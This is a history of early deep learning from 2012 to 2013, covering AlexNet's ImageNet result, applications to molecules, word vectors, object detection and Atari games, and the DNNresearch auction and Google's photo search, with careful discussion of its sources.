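The gain from two cards probably understates the benefit of size. The one-card network kept the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers at full size, so it had almost as many parameters as the two-card network. Removing one of the middle layers did more harm than halving the number of filters, even though each middle layer holds only about 1% of the parameters. The researchers concluded that depth was important.

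On the photographs from the 2010 contest, AlexNet's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the best published system, which used Fisher vectors. (The abstract by Krizhevsky and colleagues on the conference's website gives AlexNet's error rate as 39.7%, presumably from an earlier version.) This lead of 8.2 points is several times larger than the gain from any feature in the table, so the network would have stayed ahead if any one of them had been removed.

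The paper says that the network overfitted substantially without dropout but gives no figure. In July, Hinton's group had reported an error of 48.6% for a version without dropout. That would have put it behind the Fisher vectors, though it also had fewer layers. This is some evidence that, contrary to Schmidhuber's view, dropout was needed to win, at least against the best system published by then.

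### 15.3% or 16.4%?

The 2012 contest drew 107 registrations and 30 submissions, according to the organisers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012). Each team had to label 100,000 new photographs. ImageNet (2012) lists six teams in the main task. The table gives each team's best result and Toronto's second entry.

| Team | Method | Top-5 error |
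|---|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training images | Seven convolutional networks | 15.3% |
| Toronto, with only the contest's images | Five convolutional networks | 16.4% |
| University of Tokyo | Fisher vectors from four kinds of features | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Fisher vectors | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA, a French research institute | Fisher vectors | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | Colour features, coded in a similar way | 29.6% |
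| INRIA and Xerox, a second team | Fisher vectors, matched to category averages | 34.5% |

Both of Toronto's figures come from averaging the predictions of several networks. A single network had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five gave 16.4%. For the lower figure, the team first trained two more networks, each with an extra convolutional layer, on the whole ImageNet collection of autumn 2011, which had 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories. They then retrained these two on the contest's images. One such network had an error of 16.6%, and averaging both with the original five gave 15.3%. The team called the first stage pretraining, but it used labels, unlike the pretraining in Hinton's belief nets.

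The fair comparison with the other teams is between error rates of 16.4% and 26.2%, a relative reduction of 37%. That difference is about 9,750 photographs, far too many to explain by chance. With the extra images the reduction was 41%, which the 2017 prologue rounds up to "almost halved". Even one network made 30% fewer errors than Tokyo's combination of four classifiers.

Averaging was also easier for the Toronto team than for its rivals, because a softmax layer produces probabilities, which have the same meaning in every network. A team that combined support vector machines had to put their scores on a common scale first.

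In a later analysis, ImageNet's organisers found that the Toronto entry beat Tokyo's on nearly all of the 1,000 categories. Toronto also won the second task, which required drawing a box around the object, with an error of 34.2% against Oxford's 50.0%, again using only the contest's images. On this task it had no advantage in the 239 categories whose objects were hardest to locate. Tokyo won a third task, telling apart 120 breeds of dog, but Toronto did not appear in those results.

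AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates how far AlexNet was ahead of the trend. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 points the next year, which put AlexNet about three years ahead of a linear trend. The lead is four years if the trend is based on the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is based on the reciprocal. All three estimates are rough at best because they rely on a single earlier change.

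They may also be too low, because the 2012 test was probably harder. Xerox had won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012, its researchers reported that better training had improved their system by about two percentage points on the validation images, yet it got 27.1% of the new test photographs wrong. The dog breeds added that year may be part of the reason.

### The workshop in Florence

The organisers presented the results on 12 October 2012 at the European Conference on Computer Vision in Florence. Fei-Fei Li, with a baby at home in California, had not planned to attend but changed her mind when she saw the Toronto result. In her memoir, quoted in Understanding AI, she writes that most of her colleagues thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". The timetable from ImageNet (2012) put Krizhevsky last, after Oxford and Tokyo, with 25 minutes for his talk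 and half an hour for discussion.

His slides began with diagrams of a single unit, a convolution and a pooling step, because many of the younger researchers in the room knew little about convolutional networks. The liveliest account of what followed is a 2018 interview with an anonymous French vision researcher, which opens *Neurons spike back*, a history of AI by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018). The interview is more useful for the objections it records than for its details, which are unreliable. The researcher says that Hinton locked Krizhevsky in a room until the network worked, whereas in the museum's account Sutskever had the idea and Krizhevsky worked at home. The researcher also overstates the network's size, at 100 million parameters.

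One person asked whether the network would still recognise an object if the image moved. According to the interviewee, Krizhevsky did not understand the question, and LeCun answered for him from the back of the room. The question was reasonable. Convolution and pooling help with such shifts, but the first fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 36 positions in the final maps, so the design alone doesn't guarantee the same answer when an object moves. The network had to learn to give the same answer from randomly placed training patches.

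Others objected that nobody could explain how the network reached its answers. Vision researchers had spent a decade refining features whose purpose they understood, and the interviewee recalls their dismay at losing to a black box. According to the 2017 prologue, the leading vision conference had recently rejected a paper by LeCun's group on similar grounds, that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

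Sceptics also questioned how general the result was. A network that could label whole photographs might not be able to find objects within them. Other groups might fail to repeat the result, since training such a network took so much skill. And gradient descent could only be expected to reach a local minimum, which might not be a good one. Researchers began testing the first two doubts within months. Krizhevsky had no theory to answer the third, only the error rate. One of the sceptics in the room had earlier told Hinton that vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the real-world datasets they used themselves, and ImageNet was such a dataset.

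LeCun called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz that Understanding AI cites. LeCun recalled that Li asked him whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. He replied that they were exactly the same and had won all the competitions.

The organisers were more restrained in their slides, which list convolutional networks as one of three "promising techniques", alongside the winning methods of 2010 and 2011. They then asked whether they should run the contest in 2013.

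### What was new?

LeCun was right that the basic design was old. AlexNet alternates filters with pooling and learns by backpropagation, as LeNet-5 did. Rectified units were not new either, and DanNet had already combined graphics cards, max-pooling, altered training images and the averaging of several networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues compare their two-card design with the Lugano group's, whose separate network columns did not exchange data. Dropout was new, but the same laboratory had introduced it three months before the workshop. The features that first appeared in AlexNet, such as response normalisation and random colour changes, each made a small difference.

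Hsu's explanation is that AlexNet was the first to combine deep networks, large datasets and graphics cards. The Lugano group had already trained deep networks on graphics cards with 939,000 images of Chinese characters, but the claim holds for ordinary photographs. AlexNet's input had 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, and its training set had 25 times as many images.

The team's explanation is similar. In the prologue, they write that deep networks had lacked labelled data and computing power, and in the epilogue they call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". The effect of computing power is easier to check than the effect of data. DanNet had run 10 to 60 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor. At those rates, one training run of AlexNet, which took five or six days on two cards, would have taken between four months and nearly two years on an ordinary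 processor. The paper has no matching test for data, such as training the network on a tenth of the photographs. The closest comparison is with a network that first learned from 15 million images. Its error was 1.6 points lower, but it also had an extra layer.

However, Google's 16,000-core experiment shows that scale alone was not enough. Google and the AlexNet group each tested a network on the 2009 version of ImageNet, which had about 10,000 categories. Google's billion-weight network classified 19.2% of the photographs correctly on its first guess, while AlexNet, with one more convolutional layer than in the contest, classified 32.6% correctly. Unlike AlexNet, Google's network lacked shared filters, rectified units and dropout. The two groups divided the images differently, but Krizhevsky and colleagues say this hardly affects the results, and the gap is 13.4 percentage points.

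The design mattered, and most of it was available to anyone in 2011. But nobody else had made such a network large enough for ImageNet, kept it from overfitting, and written code fast enough to train it repeatedly until the settings were right. This was mostly engineering, and Krizhevsky did much of it. He and his colleagues wrote that their experiments suggested the results would improve further "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

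## Trials in chemistry, language, object detection and video games, 2012–2013

Deep networks suited speech and photographs well because both offered detailed raw data and, by 2012, large labelled collections. Researchers did not yet know how well the methods would work on other problems. Sceptics in Florence had asked whether a network like AlexNet could even locate an object within a photograph. By the end of 2013, researchers had tried the methods on drug molecules, written words, image tasks with few labels, and video games.

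### Predicting what a molecule does

A drug company cannot afford to test every molecule its chemists might make, so it uses models to predict a molecule's activity from its structure and tests the most promising ones first. In August 2012 the American company Merck opened a contest in such predictions on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The prize fund was $40,000, according to Meek (2012) in *First Boehringer and now Merck ‘gamifies’ clinical research*.

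Merck supplied 15 data sets of about 2,000 to 50,000 molecules each. One recorded how strongly each molecule blocked an HIV enzyme, and another recorded how much of each molecule stuck to proteins in the blood. Thousands of numbers described each molecule, most of them zero. Each number was the count of a particular pair of atoms at a particular distance, such as an oxygen three bonds away from a nitrogen. Entrants received the measured activities for the 75% of molecules that Merck had tested first and had to predict the activities of the rest. Predicting the later molecules is harder than predicting a random quarter, because chemists move on to new kinds of molecules, but it is closer to what a company needs.

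The score was R², the squared correlation between predicted and measured activity, which runs from 0 to 1. Merck's usual method, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown from a random sample of the molecules. Its average R² was 0.42, and the winning team reached 0.49, an improvement of about 17%. The team included George Dahl and Navdeep Jaitly, two of the Toronto students who had taken deep networks to speech laboratories. In Merck's 2015 evaluation, *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships*, Ma, Sheridan and colleagues say that in ten years they had seldom seen any method beat random forests so consistently.

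In a talk that discussed the result, Jeremy Howard of Kaggle called deep learning the biggest data science breakthrough of the decade, according to BigDATAwire's *Data Athletes and Performance Enhancing Algorithms* (2013). *Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery* (2015) notes, however, that some drug-discovery researchers were sceptical. One reason for caution was that the winning entry also used gradient-boosted trees and Gaussian processes, so the contest did not show what the networks could do alone.

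Merck's researchers tested that afterwards. They settled on a network with four hidden layers of 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000 rectified units, trained with dropout, and compared it with random forests:

| Data | Random forest, average R² | Deep network, average R² | Sets on which the network did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 contest sets | 0.423 | 0.496 | 13 |
| 15 further sets | 0.361 | 0.411 | 13 |

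The second row is the fairer test because the researchers had looked at scores on the contest's test molecules when they chose the network's settings. The gain in that row was still 14%.

Depth accounted for only part of the advantage. A network with one hidden layer of just 12 units matched the random forest. Chemists used networks of that size in the 1990s, but they first cut the thousands of descriptors to a few hundred at most, which threw away useful information. Ma and colleagues credit the larger input and dropout for much of the improvement. Unsupervised pretraining lowered R² by 0.019 on average, though their software could pretrain only logistic units, not the rectified units that worked better.

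The 0.496 also came from a single network trained on all 15 contest sets at once, with a separate output for each. Joint training helped on average but seemed to hurt on the two largest sets. In a 2018 talk, *Using Deep Learning to Predict Molecule Activity with Its Structure*, Ma traced part of the benefit to two related receptors, OX1 and OX2. Their data had 2,327 molecules in common, and activity at the two receptors had a correlation of 0.65 across these molecules, so measurements at one receptor helped to predict activity at the other.

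Merck became less enthusiastic about deep networks over time. In the same talk, Ma restated the contest result as a rise in average correlation from 0.65 to 0.70 and called deep networks an "evolutionary" solution, not a revolutionary one. Ma suggested that the descriptors left little for a network to learn. Chemists had designed them by hand, so the networks never got the equivalent of raw pixels. In 2021, Sheridan, Liaw and Tudor found that, on the same 30 data sets, a newer kind of boosted trees was about as accurate as deep networks trained on one set at a time (*Light Gradient Boosting Machine as a Regression Method for Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships*).

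### Word vectors from a network without hidden layers

Many language programs of the time represented each word by its position in a numbered list, so the numbers for "cat" and "kitten" did not show that the words were related. A neural language model instead gives each word a vector, a list of perhaps 100 numbers, and adjusts the vectors as it learns to predict the next word in a text. Bengio's group had proposed an influential model of this kind in 2003, but it was slow to train.

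Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, found most of the cost in the hidden layer. Suppose a model uses 10 context words, vectors of 100 numbers, 500 hidden units and a vocabulary of a million words. It can pick out a word through about 20 yes-or-no choices in a binary tree, which avoids scoring all million. The number of parameters used per training example is then

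10 × 100 + 10 × 100 × 500 + 500 × 20 = 511,000.

The middle term belongs to the hidden layer. If the model averages the context vectors and goes straight to the output, the total is 10 × 100 + 100 × 20 = 3,000, about 170 times less. The group at Google accepted a cruder model so that it could train on far more text. Its program, word2vec, came in two versions:

- **Continuous bag of words** averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it, and predicts the missing word.
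- **Skip-gram** takes one word and predicts the words around it, up to ten places away, with more practice on the nearer ones.

In skip-gram, each word w has an input vector v and each possible neighbour o has an output vector u. The model sets the probability of o near w to

P(o|w) = exp(uₒ·v_w) / Σᵢ exp(uᵢ·v_w),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. "Cat" and "kitten" appear near many of the same words, so they have to make similar predictions, and training gives them similar vectors.

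That October, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues introduced negative sampling, a simpler alternative to the tree, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). The model learns to tell a word's real neighbour from a few words drawn at random. Training maximises log σ(uₒ·v_w) + Σₖ log σ(−uₖ·v_w), where σ is the logistic function and k runs over the random words (*Exploring phrase-compositionality in skip-gram models*, 2016).

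The vectors turned out to capture relationships as well as similarity. Take made-up vectors of two numbers each: France (4, 1), Paris (4.2, 3) and Italy (1, 1.2). To find the word that is to Italy as Paris is to France, compute

Paris − France + Italy = (4.2 − 4 + 1, 3 − 1 + 1.2) = (1.2, 3.2).

The program then finds the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result, leaving out the three words in the question. If Rome is (1.1, 3.1) and Berlin is (2.5, 3), the cosines of their angles with the result are 1.00 and 0.94, so the answer is Rome.

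Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 such questions, some about meaning (capitals, currencies, family members) and some about grammar (plurals, past tenses). Only the exact word counted as correct.

| Model | Training words | Numbers per vector | Correct answers | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, earlier | 320 million | 640 | 24.6% | about 8 weeks, one processor |
| Bag of words | 783 million | 300 | 36.1% | 1 day, one processor |
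| Skip-gram | 783 million | 300 | 53.3% | 3 days, one processor |
| Network with a hidden layer | 6 billion | 100 | 50.8% | 14 days, 180 cores |
| Skip-gram | 6 billion | 1,000 | 65.6% | 2.5 days, 125 cores |

As the last two rows show, the simpler skip-gram model used about an eighth of the computing time, learned vectors ten times as long, and answered more questions correctly. Training on more text only partly explains its higher accuracy. When all the models trained on the same 320 million words, skip-gram answered 55% of the questions about meaning correctly, compared with 23% for the network with a hidden layer and 9% for the recurrent network.

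Many answers were wrong. Given that copper goes with Cu, one set of vectors matched uranium with plutonium instead of its symbol, U. It also produced "Yahoo" for the head of Google. The test covered only single words. In a separate test of choosing a sentence's missing word from five options, skip-gram got 48.0% right, compared with 55.4% for a combination of recurrent networks. Adding skip-gram to recurrent networks raised the best score to 58.9%.

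Word2vec has no hidden layer, so it is not strictly deep learning, but it used the same training methods, backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent, and its largest runs used DistBelief, the cluster software used for the cat detector. It also replaced hand-designed descriptions of words with ones learned from unlabelled text, and other programs could reuse these. Google's team released the program along with more than 1.4 million vectors for names of people, places and other things, trained on over 100 billion words.

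### Reusing what AlexNet had learned

A network of AlexNet's size would badly overfit if trained on only a few thousand photographs. Researchers with small data sets could still benefit from such a network if the features it had learned on ImageNet were useful for other tasks. In *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013), a group at Berkeley tested whether they were.

The group trained its own copy of AlexNet on ImageNet and froze all the weights. It then ran new photographs through the network and used the 4,096 outputs of one of the last hidden layers as input to a linear classifier, the only part trained on the new task's labels. The table gives the share of images classified correctly.

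| Task | Best earlier result | With AlexNet's features |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 objects, 30 training images per category | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Species of birds | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| 397 kinds of scene, 50 training images per category | 38.0% | 40.9% |
| Office objects in webcam pictures, learned mostly from Amazon's product photographs | 58.9% | 80.7% |

The bird result also relied on an existing method for locating a bird's parts. Without that method, the features scored 58.8%. On Caltech 101, training on one image per category gave 33.0% accuracy.

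These comparisons give the new features an advantage, because the earlier methods on Caltech 101 did not use ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs. This hardly mattered to researchers with little data, because the Berkeley group gave away its software and the trained weights. Scene recognition is the most demanding of the four tests, since ImageNet's labels are for objects, not places such as abbeys and diners. The gain on that test was only 2.9 percentage points, but the new method used a single set of features, while the earlier one combined many hand-engineered features.

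*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), another Berkeley paper, directly addressed the question from Florence using PASCAL VOC, where a program has to draw a box around every object from 20 categories. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is at least one half. A box 100 pixels square that is 20 pixels too far left has a ratio of 8,000/12,000, or 0.67, and passes, while one that is 40 pixels too far left has a ratio of 0.43 and fails. Progress on this task had been slow since 2010.

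The group called its system R-CNN, for regions with convolutional network features. It works as follows:

1. An existing program, selective search, proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object of some kind.
2. R-CNN stretches or squashes each region to 227 by 227 pixels and runs it through AlexNet to get 4,096 features.
3. A linear support vector machine for each category scores the features.
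4. Where boxes for the same category overlap too much, R-CNN keeps only the one with the highest score.

Unlike DeCAF, R-CNN also adjusted the network itself. After training it on ImageNet, the group replaced its 1,000-output layer with a 21-output layer, for PASCAL's 20 categories and "background". They then fine-tuned the network on regions from PASCAL images at a tenth of the original learning rate.

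The scores below are from a revised 2014 version, which improved considerably on the first. Each score is the mean, over the 20 categories, of average precision, which is high when a detector gives its correct boxes more confidence than its false ones.

| Detector | Score on PASCAL VOC 2010 |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model, edge features | 33.4% |
| Selective search with hand-engineered features | 35.1% |
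| Best earlier system | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | 50.2% |
| R-CNN, with a final correction to each box | 53.7% |

The second row is the most useful comparison because that system used the same proposed regions as R-CNN. Replacing its features and classifier raised the score by 15 points. On the 2007 version of the benchmark, R-CNN scored 46.2% with AlexNet's features before fine-tuning and 54.2% after, while the part model scored 33.7%. Most of R-CNN's advantage over the part model therefore came with the features learned on ImageNet. Girshick and colleagues found fewer than 1% of the 2007 test images in ImageNet's contest data, too few to explain the result.

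R-CNN was slow because it ran the network separately on each of 2,000 regions. It took 13 seconds per image on a graphics card and 53 on an ordinary processor. Many of its remaining mistakes were badly placed boxes. It found cats much more reliably (69.9%) than chairs (27.9%) or potted plants (29.5%). When the group used similar features to label every pixel of an image, they scored 47.9%, about the same as the best earlier method's 47.6%.

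The design also allowed progress on ImageNet to improve object detection, as became clear in 2014. When the group replaced AlexNet with a newer 16-layer network from Oxford, the score on the 2007 benchmark rose from 58.5% to 66.0%, though each run through the network took seven times as long.

### Learning Atari games from the screen

In the other three trials, the networks learned from correct answers, which came from labels or from the text itself. A video game provides only a score, which may change long after the move that caused the change. In December 2013 DeepMind, a young London company, released *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which described a program that learned from such scores.

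In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train a neural network with one hidden layer to play backgammon at an expert level. Similar attempts at chess and Go were less successful, and researchers showed that combining reinforcement learning with neural networks could make the estimates of future reward grow without limit. Most of the field turned to simpler linear methods with hand-engineered features.

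DeepMind's network, the deep Q-network or DQN, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in a situation s. This is the total reward the player can expect after taking the action and then playing as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The estimates should satisfy the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′. Training therefore moves Q(s, a) toward the target

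y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount, by reducing the squared error (y − Q(s, a))².

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the network's estimate for "left" is 2.0, the ball then breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the best action on the next screen has a value of 1.5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, so training raises the estimate. Over many updates, the estimates also rise for earlier moves that earned no reward but led to a position where the player could score.

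The targets depend on the network's own estimates, so they shift as it learns, whereas the label on a photograph stays the same. Successive frames are also nearly identical, and the network's current habits determine what it encounters next. If it favours moving left, it mostly gets examples from the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by using a replay memory, an idea from earlier work on robots:

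1. Choose the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes pick one at random to explore. The chance of a random action falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
2. Store the situation, action, reward and next situation in a memory that covers the last million frames.
3. Draw 32 stored moments at random, compute their targets and update the weights.

Each batch mixes moments from many stages of play, and the network can learn from the same moment several times. The method was not guaranteed to be stable, but its estimates did not diverge in any of the experiments.

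The network was small, with about 680,000 weights, roughly a ninetieth of AlexNet's. It took the last four frames as input so that it could detect movement. DeepMind converted each frame to grey and reduced it to 84 by 84 pixels. Two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 rectified units led to one output for each possible action. DeepMind used the same design and settings for all seven games, except that it changed the number of skipped frames in Space Invaders because the usual number hid the blinking lasers.

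| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning method, same test | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the earlier learning methods in the table on every game, even though those methods had help separating objects from the background. Mnih and colleagues claim a record on only six games, because DQN scored 1,075 in its best game of Space Invaders, while a program that evolved its networks and used a hand-made object detector had reached 1,720 in its best game.

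The human figures are median scores after about two hours of practice on each game. DQN scored higher than the human expert on three games. Mnih and colleagues call its play on Beam Rider "close to human performance", but its score was only 55% of the expert's on that game and 6% on Seaquest. They attribute the weak results on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the need for strategies that extend over a long time. Training also treated every gain in score as 1, which let the same learning rate work for all the games but meant the network could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

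Games with rare rewards were harder still, since random exploration might never reach a reward. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), Hosu and Rebedea made progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye by starting the program from positions that human players had reached. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), success on a set of 57 Atari games came in 2020.

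## How companies bought and deployed deep learning, 2012–2013

Large companies began to compete for people who knew how to build deep networks while researchers were still testing the networks on molecules, words and video games. In December 2012, two months after the ImageNet workshop in Florence, Google won an auction for DNNresearch, a company consisting of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. By May 2013, Google had put a network like theirs into a product.

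### The auction at Lake Tahoe

The first offer came from Baidu, the Chinese internet company. Yu Kai, a researcher who had met Hinton at a conference, had recently started working there. According to *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million to join it in Beijing. Hinton declined, but other companies were interested too, and he did not know how much the three of them were worth.

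Hinton told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field, that a Toronto colleague who was an expert on auctions had advised him to hold one. In an auction with rising bids, the price normally stops rising when the second-highest bidder drops out, so the seller does not need to name a price. DNNresearch existed only to give the group something to sell.

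The bidding took place in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, where the NIPS conference met that December. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, the London start-up that later released the Atari program. Each bid had to exceed the last by at least a million dollars.

| Price | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the bidding | DeepMind dropped out |
| $20 million, then $25 million | The three large companies kept raising their bids |
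| Over $30 million | Microsoft quit |
| $37 million | Microsoft came back, then quit for good |
| $42 million and $43 million | Only Baidu and Google were left |
| $44 million | Hinton and his students stopped the auction and chose Google |

Baidu and Google were still raising their bids, so at least one of them would probably have paid more. Hinton gave Mitchell several reasons for stopping the bidding. The sum already seemed as much as anyone could want, and he could not fly at the time, which ruled out working in China. He had also spent the summer of 2012 at Google with Jeff Dean and had liked the group. *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025) calls him a "64-year-old intern" that summer. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had also asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone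 else's".

### How good is the evidence for $44 million?

Documents from 2013 confirm the sale but not the price. The University of Toronto's press release of 12 March, *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), names the three founders and announces that Krizhevsky and Sutskever would move to Google, while Hinton would divide his time between the university and the company. The university's longer version, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, adds that the parties did not disclose the terms.

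Google's accounts are consistent with a price of $44 million, but also with many other prices. In the first half of 2013, Google spent $344 million on 15 acquisitions other than the mapping company Waze, an average of $23 million each, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Spent $1.3B on Acquisitions So Far This Year, Mostly on Waze* (2013).

The $44 million figure comes from later accounts. One is *Genius Makers* (2021), a book by the journalist Cade Metz, which draws on hundreds of interviews and calls the sale a "$44 million moment". The *New York Times* article is stronger evidence because it cites documents detailing the auction for the bids of $20 million and $25 million. It does not make clear whether those documents also cover the later bids, and its account of Baidu's first offer relies on three unnamed people. Metz wrote the book and was the lead author of the article, so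 the two are not independent sources.

Hinton, who was in the room, gives the same final figure. He is less exact about the company's founders, telling Mitchell that he and Krizhevsky set it up, while the university's release also lists Sutskever. The newspaper mistakenly gives 16% as the accuracy with which Google's network identified cats, when that was roughly its score on 22,000 ImageNet categories. Neither mistake casts much doubt on the closing bid. But nobody has published the contract, so it is unknown how much of the $44 million Google paid in cash, or over what period.

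### What Google got for its money

VatorNews (2013) guessed that Google had bought DNNresearch for its staff, since the company was at most a year old and seemed to have no products. Google paid $44 million, or almost $15 million for each of the three people, one of whom was part-time.

Google came to own AlexNet's code and the US patent on dropout, *System and method for addressing overfitting in a neural network* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2016).

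News reports did little to explain why this was valuable. *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) described DNNresearch as specialising in "getting machines to understand what people are trying to say", although its founders had just become famous for a system that recognised objects in photographs.

*Deep Learning Comes of Age*, published in 2013 in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, was more accurate. It correctly reported the falls in error on Switchboard and ImageNet, and quoted Andrew Zisserman of Oxford, whose group had lost to Toronto, calling the ImageNet result "staggeringly impressive". But it gave much of the credit to unsupervised learning, which AlexNet had not used and which speech researchers were finding they did not need.

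### New laboratories

After losing the auction, Baidu opened an Institute of Deep Learning in 2013. In December, Facebook announced at the NIPS conference that Yann LeCun would head its new research centre. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attended the conference, which was again at Lake Tahoe. MIT Technology Review reported that not everyone welcomed the companies' arrival at an academic meeting.

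In a blog post the next month, the machine learning researcher Mikio Braun (2014) listed Amazon among the companies investing in the field. Amazon's new laboratory, led by Ralf Herbrich, had offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. But the company was hiring machine learning researchers in general, so its laboratory is weaker evidence of demand for deep networks than Facebook's choice of LeCun.

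Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010 to build a machine that could do anything a brain can do. Metz and colleagues report that its first major investor was Peter Thiel, whose venture capital firm put in £1.4 million (then about $2.25 million), a twentieth of what Google later bid for DNNresearch. Elon Musk invested about two years after Thiel. Hassabis had told him that intelligent machines might follow people to Mars and destroy them there, and Musk wanted to stay close to the technology.

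Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would remain independent. According to the newspaper, the auction changed his mind because it showed that he would have to compete with much richer companies for researchers. Three unnamed people told the newspaper that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012. If so, they started either before the auction or within weeks of it.

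DeepMind's founders set two conditions for a sale. The buyer could not use their technology for military purposes, and an independent board had to oversee any artificial general intelligence they built. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and offered $650 million, about 15 times its bid for DNNresearch. The sale followed in 2014. At that point, DeepMind was best known for a program that played Atari games.

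### From the contest to Google's photo search

Google had searched for images on the web for years, mostly using the text around them. People's own photographs usually come with no text, so a program that searches them has to work from the pixels.

In *Improving Photo Search*, Chuck Rosenberg (2013) describes how his team at Google solved this. After the contest, the team used DistBelief, the company's cluster software, to train networks similar to Toronto's. On Google's own test photographs, these networks had twice the average precision of the other approaches the team had tried. Rosenberg gives only this ratio, not the underlying figures. Google then acquired the rights to the technology and adapted it to run on its computers.

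In Rosenberg's account the test came before the purchase, which suggests that Google could build such a network without its inventors and knew what it was worth before paying for it. But Rosenberg dates neither step, so the test may have come between the auction and the deal's closing in March.

The team had to change several things to turn a contest entry into a product:

| | ImageNet contest, 2012 | Google's photo search, 2013 |
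|---|---|---|
| Categories | 1,000 | 1,100, selected from about 2,000 |
| Where they came from | A dictionary, WordNet | Popular labels on Google+ Photos |
| Training images per category | about 1,200 | 5,000 |
| Pictures to be recognised | Web photographs, like the training images | Users' own photographs |

Google chose categories that people used as labels and could recognise by sight. At 5,000 images each, the original 2,000 categories would have needed 10 million training images, about eight times as many as the contest provided. Each category also had an identification number in Freebase, a database of things and concepts, to distinguish, for example, the animal called "jaguar" from the car.

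Before the launch, the team dropped almost half the categories and kept those it could label most precisely. Precision was a problem because even a low rate of false labels can fill search results with wrong pictures. Suppose 50 of someone's 5,000 photographs show flowers. A program finds 40 of these but also labels 1% of the other 4,950 as flowers. A search for flowers then returns about 90 pictures, more than half of them wrong. If the program mislabels only 0.1% of the others, the search returns about 45 pictures, and 40 are right. This problem did not arise in the contest, because every photograph belonged to one of its categories.

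The training images came from the web, where a picture of a flower is often a carefully composed close-up, while in a family album the flower may be one of many things in the frame. Rosenberg reports that the network performed well despite this difference. It also recognised cars from outside and inside, and fairly abstract categories such as "kiss" and "meal". It mistook a donkey for a dog and a banana slug for a snake, but Google's earlier systems had made stranger errors, such as mistaking a tree for a dog. These are the developers' own impressions, and Google published no error rates for users' photographs.

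Google showed its photo search feature at its developers' conference in May 2013. It attracted little attention, and on 21 May Android Police (2013) wrote that it had "managed to fly under our radar". On 23 May, Google made it available from its main search page, which Kulick (2013) announced in *Finding your photos more easily with Google Search*. It worked only in English and only for people signed in to a Google+ account. The announcement mentioned computer vision and machine learning but not neural networks.

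A reporter for The Next Web (2013) tried the search that day and found that it worked "pretty well". According to Rosenberg, the search combined the network's labels with users' text tags and the data that cameras store with each picture, although the reporter thought that tags and captions played no part in the results.

Rosenberg puts the time from research to launch at "just a little over six months". It was a little over seven months counting from the workshop in Florence. The product launched on the search page ten weeks after the university announced the sale, which was too little time for the new employees to have built it from scratch.

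### Why companies moved so quickly

Large internet companies already had most of what they needed to train deep networks. Google had computer clusters, software for training networks on them, and millions of images. These resources help explain which companies could adopt deep learning quickly, but not why they did so in late 2012, since Google had been accumulating images and computers for years.

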